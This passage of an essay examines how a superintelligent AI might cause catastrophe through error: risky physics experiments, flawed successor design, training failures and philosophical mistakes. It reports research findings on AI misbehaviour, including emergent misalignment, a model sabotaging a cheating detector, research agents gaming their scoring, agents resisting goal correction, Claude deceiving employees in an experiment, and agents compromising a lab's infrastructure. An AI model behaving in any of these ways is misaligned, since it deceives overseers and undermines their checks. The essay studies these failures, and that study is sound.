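The report gives only P(X | A), the risk of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The second term is then one in ten million, and the total risk is at least that, however small the report's own figure. If that figure is one in a trillion, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to 800 expected deaths.

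A 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the report is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One important argument about strangelets at RHIC had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one step is wrong.

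RHIC's safety case had a gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* five years after the collider started running. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody is around to observe a destroyed planet. They tried to repair the argument with the date of the Earth's formation, and arrived at an upper limit of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators. Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the repair contained a fundamental error. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate, a young planet and an old one are equally likely to survive the next billion years, so the rate can't be inferred from when the Earth formed. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could have swept through our region before the Earth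 formed. Kent's 2003 paper had itself overstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, which he corrected in 2015.

A superintelligence would make fewer slips of this kind, and it could have a computer check every line of its mathematics. But Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the underlying theory and errors in the model, the simplified picture of the experiment. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had ignored what one form of lithium would do, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

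The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to justify. People often give bad arguments for true conclusions, and the gap in RHIC's safety case did not make RHIC any more dangerous. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use. They argue that their formula doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. No known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, they say, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it. The formula therefore matters when someone has described a way for the disaster to happen. Even then, it doesn't show that the risk is high, only that a single argument can't show it to be extremely low.

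Several arguments can be more reliable than one, just as several independent checkers can. The 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC relied on several: the black holes would evaporate; any that didn't would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in ordinary planets and stars; and dense stars would have caught even the uncharged ones. But real arguments are seldom fully independent, because the same mistaken physics can undermine more than one.

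### Vacuum decay

In physics, the vacuum is space that contains no particles. It still contains fields, each with a default value. The default value of the Higgs field determines the masses of many particles. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this value to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If you push the boulder slightly uphill, it rolls back. But there may be a deeper valley beyond the hill. If so, our vacuum is "false", or metastable, and could drop to a lower energy.

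The drop would begin with a bubble. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether anyone could do this deliberately, compares it to the bubbles in a fizzy drink. Making a bubble's surface costs energy, and filling its inside with the more stable state releases energy. If the wall costs *σ* per unit of area and the inside releases *ε* per unit of volume, a bubble of radius *r* has a total energy of

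4π*r*²*σ* − (4/3)π*r*³*ε*.

This rises until *r* reaches 2*σ*/*ε* and then falls. A smaller bubble shrinks away, and a larger one grows at close to the speed of light. Nobody would see it coming, because light from the bubble would arrive at almost the same moment as the bubble itself. Inside, the laws of physics would be so different that chemistry as we know it could not exist.

A false vacuum can also decay by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reported a calculation suggesting that this might happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, which is still extremely far off. The risk from experiments depends on whether they could trigger the decay.

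Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, put both questions to 105 physicists and got 20 replies. The first was how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, which would make decay possible in principle. The answers averaged 45.6 per cent but varied widely. Seven physicists gave between 70 and 95 per cent, seven gave 10 per cent or less, and six gave 50 per cent, often to mean that nobody can know.

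The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay, on purpose or by accident, if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 said there was no chance. Some argued that if it were possible, it would already have happened in the heat of the early universe. Five put the chance at 90 per cent or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent, which doesn't fit these counts, because five answers of at least 90 per cent would bring the average of 20 replies to at least 22.5. The split is more informative than the average, but 20 replies can't represent physicists in general, and some of those who declined feared that the media would use the results to make existing colliders look dangerous.

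*Destroying the universe* gives more reasons for its numbers. Its author thinks it about 90 per cent likely that we live in a false vacuum, but only about 25 per cent likely that even a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could trigger its decay. The 25 per cent combines a 10 per cent chance of doing so through the Higgs field with a 16 per cent chance, little more than a guess, through the unknown physics of quantum gravity.

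Triggering vacuum decay with Higgs particles would take less than a kilojoule of energy, not enough to boil a teaspoon of water, but the particles would be very hard to produce and arrange. Strumia, in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), calculates that it would take about 1,000 Higgs particles acting together, and that collisions between a few particles would almost never produce them, whatever their energy. The essay estimates that making even one suitable Higgs particle would need an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon. All 1,000 would then have to converge on one point as a single, perfectly coordinated wave. The author considers success very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system. An AI could hardly build all this by accident, so for the foreseeable future vacuum decay is an unlikely way for an AI experiment to go wrong.

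The cosmic-ray argument gives no reassurance here, though, because cosmic rays collide two at a time, and collisions of very many particles at such energies have never happened in nature. The essay concludes that we can learn almost nothing from nature's record about carefully engineered collisions. A superintelligence would be unusually good at producing arrangements of matter that don't occur by chance, so its experiments would often create conditions that have never existed in nature.

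### A simpler theory without the danger

Suppose two theories of physics fit every observation so far, but the simpler one predicts that an experiment will be harmless and the other predicts a catastrophe. Scientists usually prefer the simpler theory, with good reason. One way to formalize this preference is to halve a theory's probability for each extra bit of information needed to state it, so a theory that takes 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely.

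Even if the second theory is a million times less likely, the risk is still about one in a million if the experiment would certainly be fatal under that theory. A system that picks the best theory and acts as if it were true would put the risk at zero. The system can avoid this mistake and still prefer simple theories, as long as it keeps the others in the calculation when the stakes are high. Observation may not show which theory is right before the experiment is run, because the two may differ only under the conditions that the experiment would create. Johnson describes the same problem in collider safety, where a full risk assessment may need the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to supply.

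In the case of vacuum decay, a system that strongly prefers simple theories would take the danger seriously. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts a metastable vacuum if it holds unchanged at very high energies. Most of the sceptics in Stone and colleagues' survey expected some undiscovered physics to make the vacuum stable, which would complicate the theory.

A system able to build such an experiment would probably know about vacuum decay, which physicists have discussed since the 1970s without any means of causing it. It might not know about dangers that nobody has thought of. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. He didn't know about radioactivity, which helps keep the Earth warm, and he could not have given any weight to a theory that nobody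 had proposed.

### Harms the system would share

Vacuum decay would destroy the AI along with everyone else. A system whose goal is large harvests for the next thousand years would lose all of them if the universe ended, so it has as much reason as people do to check its physics. It could still make a capability error, but it would try hard to avoid one. A system would have less reason to be careful if its goals didn't extend beyond the next few days, or if it expected to lose everything unless a gamble succeeded.

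An engineered organism that was lethal only to people, by contrast, would not harm the AI, so a system that gave people no weight would have no reason of its own to spend resources on strong containment. Such a disaster is also much easier to cause physically, because living things already copy themselves. Johnson mentions the accidental release of a microbe from a laboratory as a plausible cause of a pandemic. The long survival of life also offers little reassurance. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits don't cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, and they give engineered microorganisms as an example.

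Biological accidents deserve more concern than exotic physics accidents such as vacuum decay. A pandemic would not necessarily kill everyone, because people can isolate themselves, but it would be easier to cause, and the AI might not be trying to prevent it.

### More experiments, run faster

An AI might run in a week as many experiments as human laboratories run in a decade. How much this adds to the risk depends on how much the experiments differ. Suppose a system runs a million a year, each with the 1 in 10 million risk calculated above. If each is a new kind of experiment with its own safety argument, and the flaws are independent, the chance of a disaster during the year is nearly 10 per cent. If all of them are variations on one experiment and rest on one argument, they are all safe as long as that argument is sound. The total risk can't be much more than 1 in 10,000, the chance that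 the argument is flawed.

Running experiments quickly adds a separate risk when harm is slow to appear. If a system starts 100 experiments a day and the first sign of a problem takes six months to show, it will have started about 18,000 more by the time anyone notices the problem.

The cosmic-ray argument still works very well for any experiment that closely copies something nature does often. A system could rely on it for a great deal of ordinary physics. But someone has to check that the match is close, including in the number of particles that collide and the speed of whatever they produce.

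Staged tests are useful for other experiments too. Kent suggested that RHIC could have begun with a cautious programme to test the physics before the full experiment. Staging works well when the harm grows gradually, because a small test then gives a small warning, but it works badly when there is a threshold. A vacuum bubble just below the critical size vanishes without causing damage, so a long series of harmless tests could end with one that destroyed everything. Outbreaks have a threshold too. An outbreak dies out if each case causes slightly less than one new case on average, but it can keep growing if each causes slightly more. Staging also gives up much of the advantage of speed, because the system has to wait for the results of one test before it starts the next.

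A fixed risk budget would account for the number of experiments. People would decide in advance how much risk of catastrophe to accept each year, and each experiment would use up part of it. Kent wanted such limits agreed before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. Some physicists suggested using the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year, as the standard. Kent was unconvinced, since we don't let an industry kill 10,000 people a year just because many more die of natural causes.

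Kent's own figure of 10⁻¹⁵ per year would be extremely hard to meet. If a safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given the flaw would have to be below one in 100 billion, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that. Applied strictly, the limit would rule out many new kinds of experiment, including some that might save a lot of lives. Kent accepted that stricter limits could delay or prevent interesting research. A looser budget of one in a million per year would allow ten experiments a year at a risk of one in ten million each. A system that worked a thousand times faster would still get only ten, unless it used some of its extra ability to find better and more independent safety arguments. Rewarding that work seems right. But a system indifferent to people would gain nothing from keeping to a budget for harms that fall only on them, so somebody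 else would have to enforce it.

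## Could it go wrong when it builds or modifies AI systems?

An AI system that builds a more capable one faces the same problem its own builders faced. It has to make something more intelligent than itself that still shares its goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem. It arises with any successor, meaning an AI system that another AI system designs, trains or modifies. An AI system that modifies itself also creates a successor.

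Suppose a crop system whose goals include both good harvests and the farmers' welfare trains a successor whose only goal turns out to be good harvests. The first system has made a capability error, because it was trying to give the successor its own goals and failed. The successor has an objective error and is more capable than the first system. The farmers are now in as much danger as the villagers whose homes stood on good soil, even though the system they trusted had their welfare among its goals.

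### Predicting a more intelligent system

An AI system can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do. If it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor, just as you could play as well as a chess champion if you could predict their every move. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). Simulating the successor exactly doesn't solve the problem, because that amounts to building it. The maker could run the simulation on a sealed computer, but would then be relying on the seal to hold and on the successor to behave the same way outside as it did inside.

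The maker can still reason about its successor in general terms. The programmers of a chess program can't foresee its moves, but they know it will try to win. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how far such reasoning can go. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building agents like itself, which approve of building more, like a pattern repeating across a floor. They used mathematical proof because a proof from true axioms adds no chance of error, while testing leaves a small chance in every generation, and these chances accumulate.

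Suppose a parent system builds a child that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. To approve the child, the parent has to infer "this is safe" from "the child has proved this safe". If both use the same rules of proof, the parent has to assume that whatever those rules prove is true, even when it has never seen the proof.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible. Any set of rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Rules that could prove the quoted statement for every X could therefore prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, so their safety proofs would be worthless. The parent can avoid this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, by trusting only a child that uses weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

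Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but none that anyone would want in a real system. One produces agents that believe standard set theory contradicts itself. In another, the parent's trust depends on an unknown number that falls by one with each generation. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suggests that the parent could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

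The obstacle is easy to overstate. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real systems would act only on formal proofs, and people trust their own reasoning without proving it sound. A system could accept a successor on strong evidence, as a company does when it hires a new director. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to accept, and it is hard to get strong evidence about a system more capable than any built so far.

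### Would a system want to keep its goals?

A system has a reason to give its successor the same goals, since this makes them more likely to be achieved. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reasoning holds. In their example, an intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

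What the AI does next depends on how much it values future rewards. Suppose it values a reward 10 per cent less for each step it has to wait. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If playing chess properly earns an average of 0.5 per step, playing properly is worth 5.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. If its current goal would give it a score of 5 and a new goal would give it 10, it switches to the new goal and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving so that nobody can change its goal back.

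A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current goals and predicts that its altered self would play carelessly. If careless play earns 0.1 a step, the change is worth only 1, so the agent keeps its goal. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current goals but doesn't realise that the change would affect how it plays. It expects 5 whether or not it makes the change, so it might change itself by accident.

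Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only changes that are harmless by the standard of its original goals. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change will do, so it shows that the agent would want a successor with the right goals, but not that it could make one. Keeping the original goals is also good for people only if those goals were good. They point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken goal.

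### How training goes wrong

Nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system into its code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", and describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. There is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Unless a superintelligence found such a theory or a different way to build AI, it would have the same difficulty predicting how its successors would behave.

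*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an accident at OpenAI in which a small coding mistake reversed the aim of training. Researchers were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards text that people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and the model stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

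The accident did no harm, and a superintelligence would be very unlikely to miss a reversed sign. But while most random bugs make a system useless, this one left its abilities intact and directed them toward the opposite of what people wanted. The same can happen with any precise description of what people like, because reversing it gives an equally precise description of what they hate.

Training can also have bad effects when the training code works correctly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions,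 the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same faulty code but the user had asked for it for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly write bad code, as well as how to write it.

Later experiments made the effect look easier to cause and easier to reverse. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time by training models on bad medical advice and similar material. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples could restore a model's good behaviour. Somebody would have to notice the problem before applying this fix.

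An AI system that learned to cheat during its own training could weaken the safeguards on the systems it helps to build. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating by AI models, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider bad behaviour, although the model still cheated.

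### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones, but people still make most of the important decisions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being added to the company's codebase, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a company video transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic says that Claude got itself running on a new family of chips in three days with almost no human help. Such a job used to take dozens of engineers months.

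Research output doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, estimates from Anthropic's figures that coding agents have more than doubled what the company's researchers get done, though some colleagues disagree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But planning made up very little of the agents' output, and a human had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

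AI models seem to be getting better at judging what to try next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful approach, and asked models what they would have done. A Claude model rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 is more than 60 per cent.

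### Plausible research that is wrong

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the greatest danger may come from AIs that do flawed safety research without meaning any harm. In his scenario, a company asks early AIs how to align a superintelligence. They produce work that looks convincing but is wrong, which Wentworth calls "slop". The company can't spot the errors, partly because nobody has aligned a superintelligence before, and uses the work to build one. The mistake becomes obvious only when the new system is too powerful to correct.

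An experiment at Anthropic gives this argument some support. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine AI agents to work on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, much as people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(trained model's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on correct answers − weak supervisor's accuracy).

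If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and training on correct answers would give 80 per cent accuracy, a method that reaches 70 per cent scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the idea badly, but people would have the same trouble applying an AI's alignment method to a superintelligence.

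The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and when the researchers fixed one loophole, the agents found others. An agent could learn the correct answer to a yes-or-no question by submitting its answers twice, changing only that one, and comparing the scores. On a set of mathematics problems, agents found that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. Some methods that exploited patterns like this even passed tests on new problems of a different difficulty.

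The researchers did catch these failures, because they had correct answers to compare with and could try the methods elsewhere. Wentworth's argument applies only to problems where no such check is available until it is too late. Aligning a superintelligence might be one of them, since what matters most is how it behaves once it can no longer be stopped. The argument also assumes that people will go ahead and rely on work they can't properly check. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that human checking will shrink, because running AI systems without it will be so productive. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every change too, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

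### Could a careful system get it right?

Botching the creation of its successor would be a disaster by a superintelligence's own standards, so it would have a strong reason to avoid doing so. It would also lose little by waiting. If it expects to pursue its goals for a billion years, putting off an upgrade for a thousand years would use up about a millionth of that time. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of losing everything by even one in 100,000. Anthropic also raises the possibility that AI systems would be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve the problem.

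This is a good reply if the superintelligence cares about the distant future, controls its own timetable and can tell when it doesn't understand what it is building. The last condition requires good calibration in an area where it has little experience. A system that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to worry about its successor's goals. Even a careful system protects people only if it cares about them, because an indifferent one would work just as carefully to make its successor indifferent too.

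The reply also doesn't address Wentworth's worry about the weaker systems that come first. They may not know enough to be careful, and companies decide how much time they get. Companies can slow down, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its most capable models again, and about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed went to other models. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but also wants international coordination.

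Testing each method on weaker systems first would catch many mistakes, as long as those systems fail in the same way as the stronger one. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, on the same insecure code, it showed almost no misalignment unless they asked it to answer in the form of code. Anyone who tested the training on the small model first would probably have thought it safe for the large one. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in models far smaller than GPT-4o, using different training examples, so someone who already knew what to look for could have found the problem by testing small models.

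## Could it reason its way to a disastrous conclusion?

Most of the errors described so far would show up eventually, in a failed harvest, a laboratory accident or a badly behaved successor, but a philosophical mistake may never do so. An AI that manages crops can tell from yellowing wheat that it has misjudged a fertiliser. If it wrongly concludes that people alive today hardly matter compared with future harvests, it could harm many people without anything in the field looking wrong.

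### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, gave this worry its name in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He argued that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many philosophical questions that people find hard, such as whose welfare counts and which irreversible commitments to make. His examples of possible mistakes include locking in today's values too early and mistreating conscious minds inside computers. People have already faced high-stakes philosophical choices, such as those about nuclear weapons and farmed animals, and philosophers still disagree about them.

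A system could be brilliant at science and poor at philosophy because of how developers train it. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai points out that training needs huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but they have no such test for whether insects suffer. If they reward arguments people find convincing, they may get a system better at persuading people than at finding the truth. Dai fears that such a system could even slow philosophy down.

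Thinking faster may not help much. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to an endless debate, in which every argument leads to counterarguments, which lead to more. If each argument has three serious replies, there are 59,049 arguments in the tenth round and about 3.5 billion in the twentieth. Nobody knows how many rounds it takes to settle a question, and people who have read the same arguments often disagree about which side is winning.

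Dai listed five ways that things could still go well:

- People could solve the important problems before they build the AI.
- They could solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to program it.
- The AI could learn to do philosophy from people.
- Everyone could agree to halt technological progress while they think, perhaps for thousands or millions of years.
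- AIs could accept correction from their users, some of whom would care about getting the answers right.

All five look difficult. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the last, because careful people and an obedient AI could work on philosophy together. Dai replied that the AI might corrupt people's values in the process, even through the questions it asked them.

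Another commenter asked how much philosophy a "pretty good" future requires, as opposed to the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that it doesn't require much. Missing the best possible future would be a loss, but not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or permanent loss of control. To show that Dai's argument implies a catastrophe, someone has to describe a particular mistake that would cause one.

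Dai still had this concern in 2026, when he discussed with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. In forum comments, he calls it "enormously risky" to go through that transition without either solving metaphilosophy or building AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he thinks solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by the progress of comparable fields.

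### Pascal's mugging

In a Pascal's mugging, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky named the problem after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

Suppose a crop system ranks its options by expected tonnes, which means multiplying the size of each possible harvest by its probability and adding up the results. It puts no limit on how much grain can matter. It is about to bring in 3 billion tonnes, roughly the world's yearly cereal crop. A stranger sends a message claiming to control unknown physics and promising 10³⁰ tonnes if the system burns the crop first. The system is almost sure that this is a lie, and puts the chance that it is true at one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The expected harvest from burning the crop is then

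10⁻¹⁵ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁵ tonnes,

which is more than 300,000 times the harvest it is sure of. The system burns the crop, almost certainly gets nothing, and people starve.

More scepticism doesn't solve the problem. If the system lowers the probability to 10⁻²⁵, the stranger can promise 10⁴⁰ tonnes. The system is safe only if its probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises grow. A preference for simple theories doesn't guarantee that, because a short phrase can describe a huge number, such as "a one followed by a trillion zeros". Even if the promise took 100 extra bits to state, and each bit halved its probability, the probability would fall by a factor of only about 10³⁰.

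The system could also reason its way into a ruinous gamble without a stranger prompting it. If it considers every theory that fits the evidence, it will find some that predict an astronomical payoff from such a gamble.

One remedy is a ceiling on value. If no amount of grain can be worth more than a million ordinary harvests, a one in a quadrillion chance of any amount is worth at most a billionth of a harvest, and the system ignores the stranger. But it would still burn the crop for a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the ceiling, because that chance is worth ten harvests. A ceiling of ten harvests would prevent that too, but the system would then value saving a hundred harvests from blight no more than saving ten.

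Another remedy is to treat any probability below, say, one in a million as zero. This protects the system from the stranger, but it also makes the system ignore the small risks from new kinds of experiments, which add up when it runs many of them.

Real systems may not reason like this at all. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticises the assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. Developers would also quickly notice if a system fell for strangers' promises, and would train it to stop. They would find it harder to notice if a system tended to take long-shot gambles it had devised itself, in situations that never came up in training.

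### When a better theory abolishes the goal

A system's goal can also stop making sense when the system learns more about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being a system's account of what exists. The paper describes a system that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its builders defined by the movement of atoms. The system then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. If its new model doesn't include atoms, the system can't work out what it is supposed to do.

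De Blanc tried to translate goals from an old model to a new one. In his test case, a system believes that it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five places. For each new place *s*, his method finds the probability *φ*(*t* | *s*) that it corresponds to each old place *t*. The value of the new place is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

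new value of *s* = sum over every *t* of *φ*(*t* | *s*) × old value of *t*.

To find the probabilities, a program searched for translations that let each model reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions of how the system would move and what it would see. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The system therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as we would hope.

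Other goals carry over less neatly. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give full value to the fourth of the five places and about half value to the middle one. The search also found several translations, depending on where it started. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would need too much computation for large models. He considered defining goals by what the system senses, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. But builders care about the world outside, and a system might manipulate its own sensors.

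An ontological crisis could be catastrophic if it removed people from the goal and left everything else. Suppose the builders of a crop system tell it to value grain and the welfare of persons, and define a person as a being with a single, continuing self. Later the system studies the brain and concludes, as some philosophers have, that no such self exists. It would then still value grain but give people no weight, because nothing in its new theory fits the builders' definition of a person.

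People go through ontological crises too, and mostly keep their values. They still wanted warm houses after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. De Blanc suggested studying how people do this. An AI that learned what a person is from millions of examples of human writing might also keep its values, because its concept of a person wouldn't depend on one fragile definition.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked on this problem, calling it concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to new situations. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, gives the example of mass after the discovery of special relativity. The example also shows the main difficulty, that a concept can have more than one sensible extension. Physicists have used "mass" both for a quantity that stays the same as an object speeds up and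 for one that grows. The two are practically equal at everyday speeds, but at 87 per cent of the speed of light the second is twice the first. A system that had learned only from examples at everyday speeds could not tell which one its builders meant. "Person" could also have more than one sensible extension if it became possible to copy minds.

### Mistaking the world for a simulation

An AI might do something terrible because it thinks nothing around it is real. Amodei suggests that a model could conclude it is playing a video game and that the way to win is to defeat all the other players by exterminating humanity.

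A system could reach such a belief by sensible reasoning. Suppose a crop system has rehearsed the release of a microbe 1,000 times in simulations it can't tell apart from reality. When the real release comes, it reasons that 1,000 of the 1,001 such occasions are rehearsals, so this is almost certainly another one. The same reasoning is correct in every rehearsal but wrong in the real release, when the system's actions have real consequences.

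Whether the belief does any harm depends on what the system cares about. Suppose a reckless release would produce useful data worth *g* in a simulation but would do damage *L* in reality, and the system thinks that the probability of a simulation is *s*. It goes ahead if

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *L*.

With *s* equal to 1,000/1,001, it goes ahead only if the real damage would be less than 1,000 times as bad as losing the data. A system that cared about people would consider a famine far worse than that, and would hold back. It would go ahead only if it were much more certain or cared much less about people.

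Believing that it is in a test can even improve a model's behaviour. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the company's safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it think that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. So a model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would. But much depends on what the model thinks the simulation is for, because a war game, unlike a safety test, rewards winning rather than caution.

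Amodei also worries that a model might take moral reasoning to extremes and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction. He presents this and the video game example as possibilities, and reports no model that has reached either conclusion. But he describes a laboratory experiment in which Claude's training data suggested that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions because it believed it should resist evil people.

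In that experiment Claude acted on a false claim, which better information could have corrected. The argument about animals starts from true facts but makes a moral error that no experiment can refute. Amodei doesn't think such failures are inevitable, or that general arguments show them to be probable. He is fairly optimistic that training a model to have a good character and explaining the reasons for its values will carry over to new situations, though he says there is no way to be sure.

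### How soon would philosophical mistakes matter?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Dai in the discussion below Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that people and AIs will have time to correct philosophical mistakes if those mistakes do little harm at first. He tentatively thought that philosophical errors would do only modest harm in total over the next subjective century, meaning the time needed for as much thinking as people would do in 100 years. He rejected the idea that people have to settle a wide range of philosophical questions before they build AI, but he accepted some exceptions, including how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, what to do about the possibility of strange physics, and how to bargain well.

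Whether the loss is modest depends heavily on the annual rate. If errors destroy 0.1 per cent of the future's remaining value in each subjective year, the loss after a century is about 10 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it is 63 per cent. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would fit a subjective century of thinking into one to ten calendar years.

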